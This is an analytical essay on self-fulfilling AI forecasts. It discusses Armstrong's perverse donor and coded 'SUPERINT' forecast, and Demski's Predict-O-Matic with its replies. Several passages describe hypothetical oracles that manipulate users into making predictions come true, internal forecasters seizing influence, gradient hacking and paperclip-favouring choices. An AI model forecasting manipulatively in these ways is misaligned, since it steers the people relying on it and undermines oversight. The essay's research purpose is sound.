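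A common measure of such models is the chance that a random survivor had a higher forecast than a random patient who died, counting ties as half. If the two groups are the same size, the measure rises from 0.60 before the new policy to 0.71 after it. The model looks better because patients it ranked low now die more often. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found in simulations that this can happen without extreme treatment effects.

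A different check, comparing forecasts with survival rates, would catch the problem, because the model still forecasts a 40% chance of survival for patients of whom only 20% now survive. But an engineer who sees the mismatch might retrain the model on the new data. It would then correctly forecast 20%, and the patients would still go without treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise treating accuracy as the thing to monitor and repair. They also prove that, in the setting they study, a model whose forecasts match survival rates both before and after its introduction can't have changed any outcomes, so it was useless for choosing treatments.

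If the centre set its cut-off at 30% instead, it would face the same choice as the oracles in the stories. A forecast of 40% survival would keep the fast-growing group in treatment, and 40% would survive, while a forecast of 20% would end their treatment, and 20% would survive. Both forecasts are self-consistent, but the expected squared error is 0.24 for the 40% forecast and 0.16 for the 20% forecast. A system that maximised its accuracy would therefore publish the 20% forecast, even though more patients would die as a result.

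The radiotherapy case is invented, but doctors do use forecasts to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with poor prospects from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Withholding treatment does no harm if the doctors are right. The score's accuracy doesn't show whether they are, so they would have to compare patients whose doctors used it with patients whose doctors didn't.

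### How good are AI forecasters, and who listens?

The medical model doesn't need to persuade anyone. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, list reasons why people treat a prediction as credible. One is that an organisation has designed a process to use it. Others are the forecaster's reputation and other people's reliance on the forecast. An oracle without a built-in process would need one of these other sources of credibility to sway an electorate.

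By late 2026, AI systems have some claim to a reputation for accurate forecasting. They are usually compared with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts of world events were unusually accurate. On ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who answers "50%" to everything scores 50. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. General-purpose language models with no special tuning score just over 61.

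The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are answering different ones now. The institute adjusts for differences in difficulty, but acknowledges in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with a fixed score from one 2024 project rather than with superforecasters who are competing now.

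The forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, its professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points per question. According to Metaculus, the gap was 1.25 points over 99 questions in spring 2026, and by summer it had shrunk to 0.26, far too small to distinguish from luck. Wilson (2026) notes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. But in September, Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) that an AI had won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time.

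Matching the best humans still leaves a lot of uncertainty. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that later happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't. The oracles in the stories are usually far more accurate, so people trust them more.

The audience for AI forecasts also seems quite different from the one in the stories. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, names three startups that build specialised forecasters, FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen, and presents these systems as a replacement for hiring a team of superforecasters, which costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A client who buys a private forecast can act on it, but can't start a bandwagon without publishing it. Alexander also says it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously. Competing systems may also disagree. Metaculus had 274 bots in its summer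 tournament, and if half of them predicted a win for candidate A and half for candidate B, bandwagon voters would have no clear favourite to follow.

Election forecasts already reach the public. Westwood and colleagues counted about 16 mentions of election probabilities a day on American cable news during the 2016 campaign. On election night in 2018, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial results in its live forecast and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. The odds on the betting site PredictIt soon rose above 50% too, so competing forecasts don't always correct one another. An AI that took over a popular forecasting site would reach its existing readers, whether or not they trusted AI.

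To steer an election deliberately, an oracle would also have to know how voters would respond to each forecast it might publish. AI forecasters seem to be weaker at such questions about cause and effect. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought the systems were improving but still behind superforecasters.

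The institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. The same method could test whether an oracle can predict its own influence. Researchers could show the players a different forecast after each reload and check whether the oracle had predicted the effect of each forecast.

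## Can the only accurate forecast be a terrible one?

In the market, election and hospital examples above, the oracle could usually have published a less harmful forecast that would also have been accurate, or nearly so. *Predicting perverse donors*, a blog post by the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a case in which the only accurate forecast costs a charity a million pounds.

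A rich donor is willing to give a charity up to £2,000,000 and has already written a cheque for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the size of the gift, then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than the prediction. If the charity predicts £1,000,000, it gets £999,999. The charity can be exactly right only by predicting £0, because the donor can't give less than nothing, and then it gets nothing. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, the only accurate prediction is the maximum, £2,000,000. Both answers stay the same if the donor changes the amount by a penny or £100 instead of £1.

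One commenter asked why anyone would treat this number as a prediction, since a charity that wants money should name the highest amount. Armstrong agreed that a charity optimising for income would do that, predicting £2,000,000 and accepting an error of £1. But the predictor in the story optimises only for accuracy.

### Why the first cheque stops mattering

The donor's response function is R(P) = P − 1, with a floor at £0. It doesn't include the first cheque, which Armstrong points out could have been for any amount without changing the accurate prediction. In the square from the 1954 proof, the donor's line runs just below the diagonal and meets it only in the bottom left corner. The gap between the lines makes the difference between £0 and £2,000,000, though on paper it would be thinner than the pencil line.

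The first cheque matters again as soon as the donor gives it any real weight. Suppose the donor takes a weighted average of the original plan and the prediction, with weight w on the plan, and then subtracts £1. The accurate prediction now solves

P = w × 1,000,000 + (1 − w) × P − 1,

which comes to £1,000,000 minus £1/w. If the plan has a weight of 10%, the accurate prediction is £999,990, and if it has a weight of 1%, £999,900. The accurate prediction reaches £0 only when the weight falls to one part in a million. The story therefore needs a donor who almost completely ignores a decision already made.

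The donor is also a borderline case in the theory of retraining. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studies predictors whose makers repeatedly retrain them on the outcomes of their own forecasts. For a single number and squared error, this process settles if the outcome moves by less than £1 for each extra £1 in the forecast. If it moves by exactly £1, as the donor's gift does, the process can fail to settle. The gift does stop falling when it reaches the £0 floor, but only after a million rounds. With a weight of just 1% on the original plan, retraining would get to within £1 of the accurate £999,900 in about 460 rounds.

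Something similar could happen at a bakery that bakes exactly as many loaves as it expects to sell and always drops one on the floor. If 200 customers want bread and the forecast is 100 loaves, the bakery sells 99. A forecaster that copies the latest sales figure then predicts 99 for the next day and 98 for the day after. Only a forecast of zero is exactly right, and the number of customers doesn't change that, just as the donor's first cheque didn't. If the bakery instead bakes 5% more than the forecast, sales climb to 200 and stay there. A real baker would probably notice customers leaving without bread long before the forecast reached zero.

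Like the school counsellors' cut-off, a sudden jump in the donor's behaviour can make every prediction inaccurate. Armstrong's example is a generous donor who gives £1 more than the charity asks for, but nothing if it asks for more than £1,999,999. Any prediction up to that limit is £1 too low, and any prediction above it is too high by almost £2,000,000.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a forecasting system that is meant to have no stake in what its forecasts bring about. When no forecast is self-consistent, they suggest publishing one whose error is close to the smallest possible. For this donor, that leaves two million whole-pound predictions, from £0 to £1,999,999, tied at an error of £1. They want people to write down and audit the rules for selecting what to publish. In this case those rules, not accuracy, would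 decide how much the charity gets.

The pull towards extreme forecasts can remain even when no accurate forecast exists. In Perdomo's example of a chance that is always one point away from the forecast, randomly mixing forecasts around 50% gives an expected squared error of about 0.25, the worst available. A forecast of 0% or 100% is also wrong by one point, but its expected squared error is only 0.01 because the outcome is nearly certain.

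### How much does a pound matter?

In the original story, any prediction of £1 or more is wrong by exactly £1. Nobody planning a charity's budget would care about an error that small, so the story leads to a prediction of £0 only if the predictor is meant to avoid even a £1 error.

Ordinary variation would also hide the £1 shortfall. If gifts vary by about £50,000 for reasons unrelated to the prediction, the average of n gifts is uncertain by £50,000 divided by the square root of n. A predictor would need about 2.5 billion donors to reduce that uncertainty to £1.

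However, this variation doesn't make the first cheque matter again. Suppose a predictor repeats the last gift it saw, and each new donor copies the prediction, less £1. With no limits on the prediction, chance would typically move it about £500,000 up or down over a hundred donors, while the missing pounds would lower it by only £100. The £1 therefore contributes little, and the prediction drifts away from the donors' original plans because nothing pulls it back.

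How the predictor learns also makes a big difference. If gifts didn't vary at all, the forecast would fall by £10,000 over 10,000 donors with a predictor that copied the latest gift, but by less than £10 with one that averaged all past gifts.

Accepting any prediction within £1 of the truth would not reliably solve this problem. Every amount from £0 to £2,000,000 would then qualify, and their average is £1,000,000, the amount the donor would have given without a prediction. Armstrong calls this match a coincidence. If the first cheque had been for £300,000, the average would still be £1,000,000. And if the donor missed the prediction by £1 within one narrow range and by £2 everywhere else, the rule would accept only predictions in that range, wherever it was.

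Armstrong is right that tolerance alone doesn't restore the link to what would have happened without a prediction, but it allows a second rule that could. Of all the predictions accurate to within £1, the oracle could publish the one closest to what the donor would have given if it had published nothing. Its makers would then need a good estimate of that amount, which may be hard to get if donors always ask for a prediction.

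Armstrong compares the donor to a game in another post, *Go hungry with Almost Free Lunches*. Two players each name an amount between £0 and £1,000,000. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named the higher one pays the other 2p. If both name £1,000,000, either could do better by naming £999,999.99 and getting £1,000,000.01, including the 2p. The other player then has a reason to go lower still, and the only pair of choices that neither player would want to change is £0 and £0.

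The first step down gains only a penny, though. The post recommends naming £1,000,000 or a penny less, and two players who ignore pennies can both become rich this way. Because they want money, they have a reason to prefer the high amounts. A predictor that ignores differences of a pound and has accuracy as its only goal has no such reason to choose one acceptable prediction over another.

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) suggests that an oracle should answer with a range. Under certain assumptions about how people respond, one end is what would happen if the oracle declined to answer, and the other is the forecast it would reach by starting from that outcome and repeatedly correcting itself. The range would be £0 to £1,000,000 for the donor who subtracts £1, and £1,000,000 to £2,000,000 for the one who adds £1. It always includes the first cheque,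 which restores the link that Armstrong says is missing. A charity could hardly plan a budget around such an answer, but it would learn how much depends on the prediction.

### Forecasts that carry an idea

Armstrong admits the donor is implausible. Real donations usually involve several people and a purpose, and no donor can give more than they have. Armstrong is more worried about forecasts that suggest something new to do. Naming the most undervalued share on an exchange, for example, amounts to advising people to buy it.

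In Armstrong's main example, a company worth £1,000,000 makes a profit of £100,000 a year, and its owner asks a capable AI to predict next year's profit. If the AI answers zero, the owner assumes a serious problem is coming and gives up, so the company closes and the forecast comes true. If the AI answers £10,000,000, the owner searches the company's projects for one that could earn that much. All but one are safe and dull, so the owner cancels those and puts everything into the remaining gamble, which succeeds.

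The forecast of zero depends on the owner not asking why. The company had no serious problem, so an owner who looked for one would find none. Like Merton's depositors, the owner who quits mistakes an effect of the forecast for its cause. Closing a company also costs money, so if the owner has to spend £30,000 on leases and redundancy pay, the accurate forecast is a loss of £30,000, which would be even more alarming.

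Heitzig describes a similar case in which confidence falls gradually. A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors read the answer too. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% are all self-consistent, though 80% is unstable. In Heitzig's worked example, the chance of success would be 40% if the oracle declined to answer. If the oracle publishes 40%, the chance drops to about 31%. If it then corrects its forecast to 31%, the chance drops to about 23%, and further corrections take it towards 10%, even though the founder and her investors learn nothing about the business itself.

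The £10,000,000 forecast works differently, because it gives the owner a reason to search for something specific. Once the owner finds the gamble, they can judge it on its merits, whether or not they trust the AI. The startup's investors can't do the same with a forecast of 10%, because its accuracy depends on how they react to it. A forecast that leads someone to an idea can therefore be useful, and if the AI has good reason to think the project will pay, this one has made the owner rich.

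Armstrong's strangest forecast is a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The digits can be divided into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, and the letters at those places in the alphabet spell SUPERINT. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence and builds one. It earns the company exactly that profit, and then bad things happen. Armstrong adds that the AI could have just worked out that this number would come true if published. It wouldn't have to be malicious or want a superintelligence.

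The owner would have to be very good at interpreting hints. There are 40 ways to divide those digits into letters, and most give gibberish such as AIBAAFEAHIADT. Fourteen digits can distinguish 100 trillion messages, which is enough to single out a word but far from enough to explain how to build a superintelligence. The owner would already need to know how to build one, or know whom to pay to do it.

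A written explanation could convey a much more detailed idea without any code. The forecaster that Bengio and colleagues propose can publish the statements it relied on along with its number. Such an explanation could contain an entire business plan, although people could also read it and see what it was suggesting.

### Could a forecaster find these numbers?

According to Armstrong, whether a purely predictive AI would make such forecasts depends on how self-confirming the strange forecasts are compared with ordinary ones, and on whether the AI can explore the possibilities well enough to find them.

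Armstrong considers the first condition very hard to judge because, as in the donor example, a tiny error in every ordinary forecast can make an extreme one the most accurate. Suppose, in the company example, that an ordinary forecast of £100,000 typically misses by £20,000. Then a forecast of zero has a lower expected squared error only if the chance that the owner quits is above about 96%.

The £10,000,000 forecast is much less accurate if the project is a gamble. If the project has a 10% chance of earning £100,000,000 and a 90% chance of earning nothing, the forecast is right on average but has a root-mean-square error of £30,000,000. An AI that maximised its accuracy would avoid this forecast unless it knew that the project was safe.

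Armstrong thinks the coded forecast could be exactly self-confirming at almost any value, since a powerful enough AI could make any number come true. But the new AI would have to aim to make the old forecast right. If it instead tried to earn as much as possible, it would almost certainly miss £192,116,518,914.20, probably by billions.

The second condition led to a disagreement in the comments. One commenter argued that a simple sequence predictor, which continues the patterns in its past data, could never find these forecasts because its data would contain nothing like them. Armstrong accepted part of this, agreeing that a predictor that has always made ordinary stock market forecasts is unlikely to suddenly produce a highly manipulative one.

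Armstrong fears that the AI could slowly become better at influencing people. They adjust their behaviour slightly in response to ordinary forecasts, so the AI could learn which of those forecasts are most self-confirming. Armstrong expects that it would become quite standard for the AI to forecast zero profit so that the shareholders close the company. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), Armstrong describes even a sequence predictor as trying to make self-confirming predictions if its predictions go out into the world.

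The commenter's objection is convincing for a simple predictor that learns only from events before it had any readers, but it fails if developers keep retraining the predictor on what happens after its forecasts. The bakery's forecaster can reach a forecast of zero by copying sales figures, even if it has no model of how bakers behave. One of Armstrong's simulations produced a similar slide to a limit.

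Still, this kind of learning needs a series of small steps that don't make the forecasts noticeably less accurate. The donor case provides them, because each lower forecast is as accurate as the last. A healthy company might not, because if the AI forecasts £80,000 instead of £100,000, the owner may cut costs or look for new customers, which raises the profit and makes the forecast less accurate. The AI would have to get through many such inaccurate forecasts before it reached one low enough to make the owner quit.

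An AI could learn more easily from companies that are already close to shutting, since a forecast of £2,000 instead of £5,000 might be enough to close one. If it served thousands of companies, it could learn from these cases that low forecasts often come true, and then make them about healthier companies too. It could not learn to make the coded forecast this way, because an error of a single penny, to £192,116,518,914.21, makes the digits spell SUPERINU.

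Even a system that understands its readers well might be unable to calculate a self-consistent forecast. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when outcomes move slightly more than one-for-one with forecasts, finding a nearly stable set of forecasts can be as hard as finding equilibria in games in general, for which nobody knows an efficient method. But this is a worst-case result about predictors with many interacting parts. A system could find a self-consistent forecast of one company's profit just by trying different numbers on its model of the owner.

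Bengio and colleagues train their forecaster on a fixed set of data to try to keep it from gradually learning manipulation. What happens after it publishes a forecast never affects the same round of training, so it gets no feedback on the forecast's effects. Developers may add those later events to the data for the next version, which could then learn that owners often give up after a forecast of zero. But the training still wouldn't reward it for using that knowledge to make its forecasts come true.

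## What does the Predict-O-Matic story argue, and how was it answered?

Armstrong and a commenter disagreed about whether a machine that only continues the patterns in its data could ever find self-confirming forecasts. The best known of the oracle stories, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, is largely an argument about the same question. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski posted it on the forum LessWrong on 15 October 2019. It has 364 points from readers on GreaterWrong's page of posts about *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*. MIRI, an AI alignment research institute, recommended the story in its newsletter.

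The Predict-O-Matic answers questions about almost anything. It learns in roughly the way neural networks do. After each outcome, a training procedure makes small changes to the machine that would have brought its prediction closer to what happened. An intern, an engineer, a mathematician and an economist argue about what the machine would do once people act on its predictions.

Demski chose fiction partly because characters can explain a view confidently without every caveat. In a follow-up post, which GreaterWrong (2019) dates to 17 October, Demski doesn't confidently endorse any of the characters' views. The ending was partly meant to show that the characters were all wrong, because the subject is so complicated. They mostly argue about whether something terrible will happen, but Demski cared more about understanding how the machine would behave than about building safe oracles.

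### Does the machine have to choose?

The intern argues that several predictions would be correct if the machine made them, so it must choose between them somehow. At Merton's bank, for example, forecasts of 5% and 95% would both come true.

In the follow-up, Demski accepts this for one kind of system. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements nobody has yet proved or disproved, finds self-consistent forecasts by exhaustive search. Its designers can then add a rule for selecting the best one. But the search takes a great deal of computation, and ordinary learning algorithms don't do anything like it.

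The mathematician in the story describes those ordinary algorithms, which make a machine's outputs more like past observations. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, instead favours whatever behaviour earns more reward. In one version of the bank example, a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its depositors stay calm and a 99% chance if they panic. A system that pursued a good score, and had tried both forecasts, would publish 99% because that forecast scores better. A system that copied past failure rates, and started with data from before it had any readers, would publish 5%. About 5% of the banks would then fail, so it would keep publishing 5%.

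The intern is right that something determines which forecast the machine publishes. But that could be the machine's starting point, and the machine might never compare the two forecasts.

The mathematician adds that a learning machine may never reach a self-consistent forecast. Its forecasts could cycle or wander forever. Demski compares this to fashion. For a long time, the general expectation that businessmen would wear neckties kept them wearing neckties, but some other fashions lose their appeal when too many people adopt them.

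Whether the machine's forecasts settle can depend on how far it adjusts them after each result. In the invented wheat case, the chance of a glut is 100% minus the published chance, so a machine that starts at 20% and always copies the latest rate of gluts swings between 20% and 80% forever. If it moves only nine tenths of the way towards the latest rate, its forecasts go from 20% to 74%, 31% and 65%, and approach 50%. If growers reacted three times as strongly, it would have to move less than halfway each time for its forecasts to settle.

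Very small adjustments are not a complete solution, because conditions may change before the machine has adapted to them. Demski therefore objects to picturing this kind of learning as a walk downhill towards the smallest error. Each adjustment relies on the future resembling the past, so it may not reduce the error when predictions change the future.

### The economist's two markets

The economist first compares the machine to a decision market, where traders bet on what would follow from each possible decision and someone then chooses the decision with the best forecast outcome. This comparison suggests that the machine weighs the effects of its predictions, as a reward-seeking system might. The economist later decides that the machine is more like an ordinary prediction market, where traders simply bet on what will happen.

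Traders in a prediction market can profit by causing surprises. Suppose a 3-cent contract pays $1 if a town's waterworks shuts down in March. A trader who buys 10,000 contracts for $300 and then sabotages the waterworks profits by $9,700. A trader who sells the same number of contracts and guards the waterworks can make only $300. Demski has noted elsewhere that a market on how long public figures will live works as an assassination market, because it rewards anyone who bets on a death and then arranges it.

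Something similar could happen within a machine that contains many rival forecasters and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. In a later post, Demski considers a machine that updates these weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each forecaster's weight by the probability it assigned to what happened. A forecaster gains weight when it predicted an event that its rivals did not, but the weights stay the same when all of them predicted it.

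Suppose two forecasters have equal weight, and both give a 90% chance to a quiet month. If the month is quiet, their weights stay equal. If one of them could cause an event that it had given an 80% chance and the other had given 1%, its weight would rise from 50% to almost 99%. The machine as a whole would have given that event only a 40.5% chance, so the event would hurt the machine's accuracy while giving one forecaster control of it.

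The forecaster would need some way to cause the event. Demski's example is a diagnostic log that engineers read, where a forecaster could print a stock tip that nobody else expected. The published predictions might also cause the event if people acted on them.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes the opposite danger, in which a system becomes more accurate by making the world more predictable. Which danger applies depends on the training, because predictable events help if it favours accuracy for the machine as a whole, while surprising events can help more if it favours one internal forecaster over another. The comparison with rival traders fits most neural networks less well because they are trained by adjusting a single set of numbers, although Demski mentions the idea that a large network contains many smaller ones that compete for influence.

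A commenter called Isnasene suggested the machine would still make only predictions that come true, but would favour those that surprised outsiders. Demski thought the real situation was more complicated and didn't yet know how to think about it.

### What Demski stands behind

The idea Demski calls critical is closest to the mathematician's. The machine receives the prediction it should have made, and training moves it towards a version that would have made that prediction. This is much narrower than learning to make decisions in general. Demski thinks the economist's second comparison points to the same distinction, but calls that discussion loose because the economist introduces a new model without addressing most of what the others said.

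The engineer in the story suggests that the machine might make its errors as large as possible, because minimising something in one direction means maximising it in another. This is the claim Demski is least committed to. Demski thought of it while writing and called it a speculative conjecture. For it to be true, training would have to reward better answers while also, in effect, rewarding events that make good answers harder. But the machine affects both its score and the world through the same predictions, and Demski couldn't see how the two effects could be separated.

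Evan Hubinger, who was later lead author on *Conditioning Predictive Models*, objected that all the characters discuss what the machine would do after unlimited training and ignore its inductive bias. Inductive bias is the tendency of a learning method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Two systems might have identical prediction records, one because it only extrapolates and the other because accurate predictions currently serve some aim of its own. Their records wouldn't be enough to tell which kind of system training had produced.

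Demski agreed and described the ending as a nod to this possibility, though the story hints at something slightly different called gradient hacking, in which a system influences its own training. One later reviewer disliked the story's ninth part because the machine deliberately influences people's personalities even when this makes its short-term predictions worse, which didn't seem to the reviewer to fit a machine that aims at accuracy. The objection is fair if the ninth part is supposed to follow from the earlier conversations, but inductive bias or gradient hacking could produce a machine with a different aim.

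### A machine that doesn't recognise itself

John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) argued that the machine would not make self-fulfilling predictions by default. Machine learning programs look for patterns in data about themselves as they do in any other data. The Predict-O-Matic's model of the world might therefore include an object called the Predict-O-Matic, whose predictions tend to be right, without treating that object as special. Maxwell calls such a machine a dualist, after the philosophical view that the mind is separate from the physical world.

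In the story, the engineer argues that the machine's answer is its prediction of what it will observe. Asking what it predicts given its answer is then like asking how likely an event is if that event happens, which must be 100%. Maxwell replies that the machine would need to travel in time to use its answer as evidence while still working that answer out.

The engineer also seems to confuse a prediction with the event it describes. At Merton's bank, publishing a forecast of failure makes failure 95% likely, and a machine that accounted for this would have no reason to forecast 100% instead of 95%.

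Maxwell illustrates the missing step with a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued and still will be in a month. But publishing this forecast could make investors sell until the shares were no longer overvalued. The analyst drops the column and looks for a forecast that would still be true after people had read it. A prediction program wouldn't check its answers like this, or search for a better one, unless someone had built it to do so or it had learned to.

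This is a good reason to doubt that the machine would search for self-consistent forecasts by default. Its first answer could still be harmful, and even inaccurate, since publishing the column about Acme would have made it false. A company selling forecasts would also have a commercial reason to add the check, because customers acting on them would soon notice that their actions often made the forecasts wrong.

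A machine that does examine its own role can get stuck in an endless loop of simulating itself. Maxwell imagines that the Predict-O-Matic models the whole world roughly and then adds detail about whatever matters most to a question. If its own next prediction matters, it has to simulate itself, and the simulated machine has to do the same. The program might hang, which would be useless but not obviously dangerous. Or a safeguard might replace the detailed simulation with a rough description of the machine.

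Hubinger doubted that the machine would remain a dualist. Training favours simple models, and a machine that needs a model of itself can save space by using the same machinery to make predictions and to represent how it makes them. Maxwell answered that a program for compressing files isn't unusually good at compressing its own source code. But Hubinger pointed out that in a network such as GPT-2, training also produces the prediction process, so any duplication would be inside the model that training is simplifying.

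On Hubinger's account, the machine has a space-saving way to predict how a machine like itself would answer. Recognising that the answer it is predicting is the one it is now producing seems to be a further step, and saving space doesn't obviously require it.

### Getting there without looking

Demski replied to Maxwell that a machine can end up making self-fulfilling predictions without searching for them. If someone often asks the machine what they are going to do, and tends to do what it predicts when they can, they become slightly more predictable. The machine learns this pattern, and its predictions then strengthen it. The predictions that work best as suggestions are the most likely to last.

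For example, a person might cook at home on 60% of evenings and eat out on the rest. Every evening, the machine predicts the more likely option, cooking. If the person follows the prediction on half of the evenings and keeps to the old habit on the others, they will cook on 80% of evenings. The machine's accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and the restaurants lose half of this person's business, without the machine evaluating the consequences of predicting a restaurant meal.

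Demski adds that a machine might come to foresee this process and predict its end result immediately. It would then be doing some of the search for a self-consistent forecast internally, though less reliably than a system designed for that purpose. There is therefore no sharp distinction between searching for such a forecast and reaching one by accident.

Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, gave a mathematical example that requires no self-knowledge. When the machine predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B otherwise. When it predicts B, B always happens. The machine assumes that its predictions have no effect, uses past observations to estimate how often A occurs, and predicts A with about that frequency. If it predicted A with frequency f, A would occur with frequency 0.99 × f. The two frequencies match only when f is zero, so the machine eventually predicts B every time.

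The machine predicts A less often over time, without having B or a better score as a goal, because a prediction of A occasionally fails and a prediction of B never does. If it gives all past observations equal weight, it needs about 10³⁰ times as many observations as it already has to halve the average frequency with which it predicts A. If it discounts old observations so that their average age is 1,000 rounds, halving takes about 69,000 rounds. The example is therefore a better guide to machines that keep adapting to recent events than to ones that learn from a long history.

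Lukas Finnveden objected that if developers grade the machine on what happens after it publishes its predictions, training will favour versions that find self-consistent forecasts. Maxwell thought this was closer to reinforcement learning than to the design in the post. Finnveden agreed that the set-up made the difference, but thought developers might adopt it without noticing the change.

### The metal box that likes paperclips

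Maxwell had offered $100 to the first commenter who gave a clear account of how a dualist Predict-O-Matic could go wrong. General worries that apply to many AI designs didn't qualify. The commenter Bunthut won with an example in which the machine has no special knowledge of itself, but has a strange theory about a metal box on the user's desk, which is in fact the Predict-O-Matic.

According to this theory, the box always makes self-fulfilling predictions, and whenever it could make more than one, it chooses the one that leads to the most paperclips. The user asks how likely it is that their digital records will survive for 100 years. The machine then reasons as follows:

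1. The records' survival depends on how much effort the user puts into protecting them.
2. The user's effort depends on what the metal box tells them.
3. The box will choose a probability that comes true if the user hears it.
4. If people expect digital records to be lost, they will keep more on paper and need more paperclips.
5. The box will therefore give the lowest probability that would come true.
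6. Because that probability would come true, it is the correct answer to the user's question, and the machine gives it.

Suppose that a forecast of either 30% or 90% would prove accurate if the machine gave it. If the user hears 90%, they maintain the digital archive, and if they hear 30%, they neglect it and print everything. The machine answers 30%. To an observer, it would appear to have chosen the answer that sells paperclips, as the theory predicts.

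This gets around Maxwell's point about time travel, because the machine needs only a rough theory of the box. It doesn't need to know its answer in advance or simulate itself in detail. The theory becomes accurate because the machine's answers follow from it. The theory about paperclips is therefore a self-fulfilling forecast. A theory that the box favours hard drives would also have come true, by leading the machine to answer 90%.

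It is less clear how the machine would arrive at the paperclip theory. If every past question had only one self-consistent answer, the machine's record would support a preference for paperclips, a preference for hard drives and no preference equally well. It would seem most natural for the machine to learn a simple theory with no preference. But once it started to act on the paperclip theory, each new question with several self-consistent answers would add evidence for that theory. After ten such questions, the record would show ten choices in favour of paperclips, and the machine would have good statistical grounds for predicting an eleventh.

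The machine in Bunthut's example comes close to steering towards a goal. Its choices consistently favour paperclips, although that goal appears only in its description of the box and the machine is just trying to answer correctly. The difference between this and pursuing the goal itself matters little for the user's records.

Kosoy's reply to Maxwell also described a machine containing many rival forecasters, one of which might have a real goal of its own. That forecaster could predict correctly until it had gained enough weight, then make a prediction designed to change the world irreversibly in its favour. It would gain more weight if the prediction came true because people heard it, and lose weight if the prediction proved false, though perhaps too late to matter.

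Maxwell had hoped that people could protect themselves by asking what would happen if they took a particular action. Bunthut was unsure this would work. If people usually took that action because of something the box had told them, the answer would again depend on the machine's theory of the box. Bunthut thought it might be safer to ask only about an action the user would take immediately after hearing the prediction, before learning anything new. Even that might fail if several people were acting on predictions from their own machines.

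### Three more routes

Maxwell announced the prize in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), raising it to $110 to make up for the delay. By then Maxwell had found other ways for a dualist machine to make self-fulfilling predictions. Some commenters had suggested building a machine that didn't know it was producing predictions, but these examples show that this may not be enough.

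**Belief in an infallible predictor.** Suppose that machine A knows nothing about itself but has learned that machine B is always right. Someone is about to ask B for advice and act on the answer. A forecasts by writing a story about the future and revising it until it is as plausible as possible. A story in which B is wrong is implausible to A, so A changes B's prediction to match the outcome. But the person would act differently on the new prediction, which would change the outcome, so A has to revise the story again. A stops revising when B's prediction and the outcome agree.

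On reflection, Maxwell wasn't certain that this would happen, because a revision that fixes one part of the story may spoil another. Maxwell therefore suggested a version in which A writes a million stories at once, each with a different answer from B, and discards the implausible ones. In all the stories that remain, B's prediction comes true.

In the bank example, where B announces either survival or failure, two stories would remain. In one, B predicts that the bank will survive and it does. In the other, B predicts failure and the depositors run on the bank. The depositors' behavior doesn't favor either story, since each prediction comes true 95% of the time. Machine A would have to choose on other grounds, such as how often B has predicted bank failures in the past. Its forecast would be self-consistent, but A wouldn't be pursuing any goal unless its theory of B included one, as in Bunthut's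 example.

A machine that simulates itself might underestimate its own computing power. It could then run a simulated copy with less power, which would run a smaller copy, and so on until the smallest copy crashed. The copy just above would predict what happens when the machine publishes nothing. The next one up would predict what happens when the machine publishes that prediction, and each further copy would do the same with the prediction from the copy below it. Maxwell describes every layer as a step closer to a self-consistent forecast.

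That is true only for some response functions. In the wheat case, the forecast would swing back and forth from layer to layer, and the final answer would depend on whether the number of layers was odd or even. For the startup in Heitzig's example, the forecast would fall from 40% towards 10% with successive layers. At Merton's bank, the first layer would give 5%, and so would every later one.

None of these chains is guided by a goal. They all start from what would happen if the machine published no prediction, so a short chain tends to stay close to that outcome when each correction is small. Armstrong's perverse donor, for instance, would lower the prediction by only £99 over a hundred layers. Maxwell's set-up also requires every copy to make the same error about its computing power, which makes this route the least likely of the three.

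The machine's operators could produce the same sequence in the real world by repeatedly asking one question. If the machine receives information about its latest prediction and people's reaction to it before answering again, its answers may keep changing until one remains accurate after people react to it. Two machines with no knowledge of themselves could also produce this sequence together if each received the other's predictions.

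Maxwell notes that a machine might foresee all these rounds and give the final answer at once, as Demski had suggested. But if it described the future in enough detail, the forecast would include the repeated questions, and people might see where they were heading and avoid a bad result. Maxwell also proposes asking for predictions that assume everyone will ignore them.

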